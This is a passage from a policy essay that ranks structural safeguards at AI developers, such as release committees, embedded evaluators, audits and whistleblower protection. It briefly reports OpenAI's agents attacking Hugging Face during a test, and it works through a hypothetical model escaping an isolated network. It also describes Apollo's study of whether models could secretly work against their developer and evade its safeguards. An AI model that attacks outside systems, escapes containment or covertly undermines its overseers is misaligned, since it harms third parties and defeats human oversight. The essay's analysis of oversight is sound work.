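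These decisions are good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety, but weaker evidence about its structure. If Altman or Glaese ordered the pauses, a successor with different priorities could decline to order the next one. If the committee insisted on them, that successor would have to persuade or defy the committee to avoid another.

The 2023 crisis may also explain why the committee has had an easier time than the old board. People are more likely to use a power, and others to accept its use, when it doesn't put the whole company at risk. Delaying a model for a few weeks leaves everyone in their jobs and costs much less than dismissing a chief executive, which threatens the value of everyone's shares.

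The comparison is worrying for Anthropic, whose trust has only the more drastic kind of power. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's general counsel assured worried investors that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. A spokesperson said the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee (TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic as it designed the trust, thought the same thing could happen there. If the trustees ever tried, they would face founders with about $20 billion each in shares and employees whom the listing has made rich. The trust might be more useful if it could also delay a single model.

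OpenAI must publish an annual report on its progress toward its mission, and the first was due around October 2026. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to list every time the committee delayed a model or demanded a safeguard, with the reasons. That list could fill in several of the entries marked "not known" in the table.

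## Comparing the structural levers at AI developers

A structural lever is a change to pay, authority, reporting, resources or outside checks that is meant to influence conduct. One example is the power OpenAI's committee has over releases. AI developers could use at least seven such levers. Regulators, directors and employees have limited influence over these companies, so it matters which changes they press for first.

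### Seven levers compared

Five questions help to compare the levers:

1. Does the lever act at the moment when someone takes the risk? That may be well before release, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.
2. Does it still work when it costs the company money?
3. Can outsiders check that it works?
4. How strong is the evidence from other industries?
5. How does it usually fail?

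| Lever | Acts when someone takes the risk | Holds when it costs money | Outsiders can check it | Evidence from other industries | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and equity terms | Indirectly | Partly | Partly, at listed companies | Good for everyday conduct, weak for disasters | Other pay outweighs it, or people chase the measure |
| Independent release authority | Yes | Depends on who can dismiss its members | Only if it publishes decisions | Fair | It hears too late or approves everything |
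| Safety reporting lines | Sometimes | Weakly | Hardly | Fair, but cautious firms choose them | A senior manager quietly overrules the safety staff |
| Ring-fenced staff and computing power | Yes, if testing comes before the decision | Weakly | Only with published accounts | Fair | Its share shrinks, or managers borrow it back |
| Internal audit | Rarely | Fairly well | No | Weak for disasters | It arrives late or sides with managers |
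| Embedded evaluators and outside auditors | Rarely | Partly | Yes, if they can publish | Good where the company neither picks nor pays them | Narrow scope and heavy redaction |
| Protected reporting by staff | Yes, if somebody notices | Partly | Rarely | Fair for getting reports, weak for getting action | People are afraid, or nobody acts |

These ratings are rough judgments. Nobody has compared all seven levers at similar companies, and most of the evidence concerns machines and loans rather than AI models.

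### One decision under each lever

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can break out of an isolated network. The developer's safety policy requires the model's success rate to be below 20%. The model succeeds in 9 of 50 attempts, or 18%, but with so few, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 31%. A rival will launch in a week, and the head of products must launch by then to meet a large revenue target. Another 400 attempts would take two weeks.

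Real assessments can be just as ambiguous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In the example, the head of products gets a $1 million bonus if she meets the target, and expects to lose $500,000 on her shares if the rival launches first. A serious incident would cost her $10 million in deferred pay and shares. Waiting makes financial sense for her only if it would lower the chance of an incident by more than 15 percentage points (1.5/10). If the company takes the revenue target out of her bonus, the threshold falls to 5 points, but she would still launch if she thought more testing would lower the risk by only 2 points.

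An independent release authority can change the outcome, but a lot depends on its rule for unclear results. If the rule is to wait until the model is clearly below the limit, an unclear result stops the launch without anyone having to argue for a delay. If the model is released unless the committee objects, its part-time members have a week to hear about the test, understand it and agree to object. The engineers who worried about Columbia were in a similar position, because managers expected them to prove the danger.

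A separate reporting line changes who settles a disagreement between safety and product staff over a launch. If the head of safety reports to the head of products, the head of products may settle it alone. If the head of safety reports to the chief executive or the board, someone else hears about the disagreement before the launch, though that person may want the revenue too.

Reserved staff and computing power could remove the conflict. With three times the testing capacity, the developer could make the 400 attempts in about five days and have its answer before the rival launched. If the true rate is 10% or 30%, this should settle the question. If it is 18%, even 450 attempts would probably leave a range of about 15% to 22%, and someone would still have to decide how to handle the uncertainty.

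Internal auditors would probably examine the decision months later and record whether the company had followed its policy. They could have changed the outcome only by noticing earlier that the policy didn't say what to do about unclear results.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, might see the result in time but couldn't stop the launch. Managers might hold back if they feared what the evaluators would publish, but a report that comes out late is less of a threat. METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the July date of the models it covered. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. At that pace, the next model could be on sale before the public can read the review of the last one.

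A tester who thinks managers are misreading the result could report it to the board's committee. This would change the outcome only if the committee could stop the launch and met within the week.

So a release authority with a cautious rule is the only lever that reliably stops this launch. Extra testing capacity can change the outcome when the true rate is far from the limit, and pay can change it when the manager thinks the danger is large. Reporting lines and protected reports help only if they reach someone able and willing to act. Auditors and evaluators mostly record what happened, which may improve the next decision.

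### Paying executives for security at Microsoft

Microsoft is the closest large example of a technology company changing executives' pay for the sake of safety. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft-hosted email accounts of senior American officials. A US government review board concluded the next year that the company could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Starting in July 2024, Microsoft tied a third of the individual performance portion of its top executives' bonuses to cybersecurity. It also made security part of every employee's performance review.

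Hopkins would recommend this, but the money involved was small compared with executives' total pay. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures, and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. The cut was about 6% of the total pay he would otherwise have received. His total pay still rose to about $79 million, mostly in shares.

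It's hard to tell whether Microsoft's new bonus scheme worked. The company has reported progress toward its own security goals, but in July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organizations. Those flaws may have been older than the scheme, and nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without it. A better test would compare how quickly Microsoft fixed serious flaws before and after July 2024.

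At an AI developer, a similar bonus would matter more to managers than to founders with billions of dollars in shares. But the company could more easily stop rewarding those managers for meeting launch dates, because that doesn't require measuring safety.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gently encourages this approach. One of its measures promotes a healthy risk culture, and the listed signs of such a culture include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and enough independence for the staff who assess risks. The drafters evidently thought culture needed structural support. But the measure doesn't specify how much of anyone's bonus should depend on safety, and a company can sign the code without publishing its bonus plan.

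### Internal audit and the three lines

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett (2023) argues for a team that reports to the board, is independent of senior managers, and checks whether the company's risk management works. The head of this team tells directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's reports on the size of the risks. Directors need this help because they work part-time and otherwise know mainly what executives tell them.

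Internal auditors at an AI developer could check whether any dangerous capabilities had gone untested and whether the people who built a model had also judged its safety. They could attend meetings and interview staff to see whether the company was following its safety policy in practice or only completing the formal steps. When Schuett wrote, none of the frontier developers seemed to have an internal audit team.

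The idea is part of a wider scheme that banks and many listed companies use. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) explains that the managers who build a product are responsible for its risks, risk and legal specialists help and challenge them, and internal auditors check the work of both. One advantage is that somebody has to look for risks that each team thinks another team is handling.

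Schuett considers whether outside auditors could do the job instead, but argues that they may lack context, that companies may not trust them with secrets, and that they see the company only at intervals. He also mentions a common complaint in other industries that internal auditors intervene too late and side with the managers they should be watching. He thinks this depends on how a company sets up the team and whom it hires. That may be right, but the company makes those choices, so it can easily set up a weak team if it wants one.

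Schuett admits that his argument for the three lines of defense rests on plausibility rather than robust evidence. He cites research linking internal audit to stronger internal controls and less fraud, but a company with honest accounts can still have a dangerous product. Internal audit would also slow releases. He thinks that if auditors had found flaws in OpenAI's risk assessment of GPT-4, the release might have come weeks or months later.

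Gomez and colleagues examine what such a team should audit. Audits of a model's behavior give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around its safeguards. Audits of governance, such as who can override a decision to hold back a model, stay valid longer and disrupt less work. This suggests internal auditors are most useful before a hard case arises. In the example above, they could have asked for a rule on unclear results months before the rival announced its launch.

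Signatories to the same European code must make someone of their choosing responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that the company manages its largest risks adequately. An internal audit team would meet the requirement, but a weaker arrangement might too.

### From a pledge to a desk in the office

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI.

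Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports. Even a company that sincerely wants scrutiny may hesitate when it sees which secrets a report could reveal.

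On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The six-person team has office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The team can't see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models.

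OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms appear in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| | September pledge | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, data and staff, but no internal Slack messages |
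| Checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments | Yes | METR can publish findings on company practices | Not part of the first assessments |
| Publication | No editorial control over main findings | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute | Varies, with redactions |
| Duration | Ongoing | Not announced | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |

Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Apollo can't publish information it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. METR had asked to study internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but its first assessment covers misbehavior in a single large training run.

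OpenAI told reporters that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It may do so, and the four assessments should teach OpenAI something useful about its models. But they don't fulfill Altman's promise, and evaluators can do little to hold OpenAI to its own safety rules if they can't check whether it follows them.

A separate METR study of Anthropic, which began before the pledge, gives some idea of how much the public will learn. METR found that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating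 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the speedup would help others go faster.

His reason is plausible, and METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what is missing, though they still have to trust METR.

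### Who picks and pays the evaluators

Gyges argues against trusting METR to restrain Anthropic, because METR has too few staff, they have too many friends at the companies it assesses, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies; ties that close might require an accountant to decline an audit.

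The developers also choose their evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised the question of who pays them in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Even if no evaluator is corrupt, developers may more often invite back the slightly more accommodating of two equally competent ones.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how much the way auditors are chosen can matter. The state already required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random to about half of 473 factories, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied with the limit, and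 the factories they audited cut pollution.

This is some of the best evidence for any of the seven levers, because the experimenters chose at random which factories got the new system. But they changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the payment. There is also no instrument for detecting whether an AI model would deceive its developer, as there is for measuring smoke from a chimney.

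Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes this last objection more broadly. She thinks it is premature to talk about auditing because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could verify. She would start by making more of the evidence public. Her point limits what auditors can certify, but they could still check simpler things, such as whether a company promised to wait for a test result and then launched without it.

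*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller system in which auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. Each audit would have one of four assurance levels. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

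Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Audit conclusions would expire automatically when the facts behind them changed, which would help with reports that describe an outdated model. These proposals would address much of Gyges's criticism, though they would need money and probably legislation.

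### The White House accord and the laws

On 29 September 2026, executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection:

1. Controls that monitor models during training and use.
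2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent board committee that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

This closely resembles the three lines of defense, with the outside auditor and the board added. But the accord has no legal force and, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*, it doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method. None of the four layers expressly includes the power to stop a release, so a company could comply fully and still launch the model in the example.

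CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to set up the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027 and have committed to minimum standards for internal controls by the same date. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before there are common standards to audit against. Still, the promises are specific, and outsiders can easily check whether the companies have kept at least some of them.

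In 2023, AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that after Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 of the signatories whether they would keep them, and only some said yes. The others may have kept their commitments anyway, but there is reason for caution about voluntary promises, which are easier to abandon once the administration that wanted them has left office.

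The new accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) mentions a 120-day period for a federal task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would put the report around the start of February 2027. Some states have moved sooner, with Illinois due to require audits from 2028 and California already protecting some employees who report dangers.

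### Protecting staff who report dangers

Under California's law, in force since January 2026, a developer may not punish certain safety employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous channel for reports, send monthly updates to anyone who files one, and tell directors and officers about such reports at least once a quarter. A company that did only what the law requires could launch the model in the example long before its directors heard about the tester's concern.

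The law covers employees whose work involves managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a problem may have to rely on weaker general protections. The law also does not include outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee can safely report.

Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, said they believed they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones.

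OpenAI's agreement with Apollo won't reassure those colleagues much. The company approves in advance which staff the evaluators may talk to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to additional people, but an employee can't use this process to raise a concern without the company's knowledge.

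Schuett suggests making internal auditors a contact point for such employees. The auditors are independent of management but still part of the company, so an employee can show them secrets without leaking anything. This is a sensible use of auditors, provided they can take the matter straight to the board. A developer could also let every employee speak privately to its embedded evaluators, who would remain bound by their own duty of confidentiality.

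### A ranking

An independent release authority should come first, as long as it must delay release when results are unclear. It acts more directly on the release decision than any other lever, and most of the others work better alongside it. The US Navy's record with submarines and reactors is encouraging, though we can't tell from it how much of the success came from the authority. The authority is weakest when nobody tells it about a danger that arises before release, so its powers should cover training and internal use, and researchers should have to report incidents to it within days.

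Reserved staff and computing power come second, because a committee that depends on managers for its evidence will usually accept what they say. A promise of resources gives little protection if the company can dissolve the team that was promised them, as OpenAI did with its superalignment team. It would be safer to promise a percentage of all computing power and let the committee decide how to use it.

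I would rank outside evaluators third. They seldom change a decision directly, but without them the public can't tell whether the committee ever refuses anything. If somebody other than the developer chose and paid them, as in Gujarat, I would rank them second. On the terms OpenAI offered in November, they belong below protected reporting, which is fourth. Protecting staff who report costs little and can reveal dangers nobody had designed a test for, but a report is useful only if somebody can act on it.

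Pay ranks fifth. A developer should stop tying the bonuses of people who make safety decisions to launch dates, but founders' shares will still outweigh almost anything a board could add to their salaries. Reporting lines rank sixth because their main benefit is to bring disputes to someone with authority, which a committee with its own staff can partly do. Internal audit ranks last because it usually works slowly and in private. Reporting lines and internal audit are both cheap enough that a large developer has little reason to go without them.

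The order also depends on who is asking for the change. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could obtain a committee with real powers because OpenAI needed their approval to restructure. A legislature without that leverage may find it easier to protect employees and require audits.

### Reasons to rank them differently

Some people would rank the founders' values above all seven levers, at least while a company is young. Founders hire the first employees, choose the first directors and decide whether to have a safety committee. At Anthropic, they still hold a majority of votes on ordinary matters, so most internal safeguards last only as long as the founders want them. Someone choosing which start-up to join or fund should therefore care a great deal about the founders' character.

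This advice is less useful for a company with thousands of employees, because outsiders can't inspect a founder's values and the founder no longer sees most of the decisions. Good values also give founders a reason to set up a strong committee early, while they are still able to give up some control. Repeatedly putting it off is also evidence about their values.

A more serious objection is that competition limits what levers inside one company can achieve. If five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%. If one developer halves its risk, the total falls only to 8.7%, and it may fall less if customers move to a careless rival. If all five halve their risk, the total falls to 4.9%.

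On this view, rules that bind every developer matter far more than any company's internal arrangements. I think that's right about the size of the benefit, but a law that made every developer hold back a model after an unclear test would still need someone inside each company to apply it and someone outside to check. Amodei presents embedded evaluators as the key step toward verifying any agreement to slow down, so competition may be a reason to rank these evaluators higher.

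The last objection is that formal safeguards can exist mostly for show. Schuett mentions the concern that a company's reputation may depend more on being seen to have outside audits than on their substance. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI audits could become box-ticking. Gyges goes further and says that presenting METR as a real check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade oversight. If a company has a committee, an auditor and an embedded evaluator, but all three are weak, officials may relax and leave the public less safe than if the company had none of them.

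The best test of a safeguard is what the company has given up because of it. METR's reviews partly pass this test, since METR publicly reported that Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive called for a slower pace, and that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold. Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's committee had twice formally asked for delays is also a good sign. But neither example shows what would happen if a delay lasted six months and a rival was about to take the company's customers.
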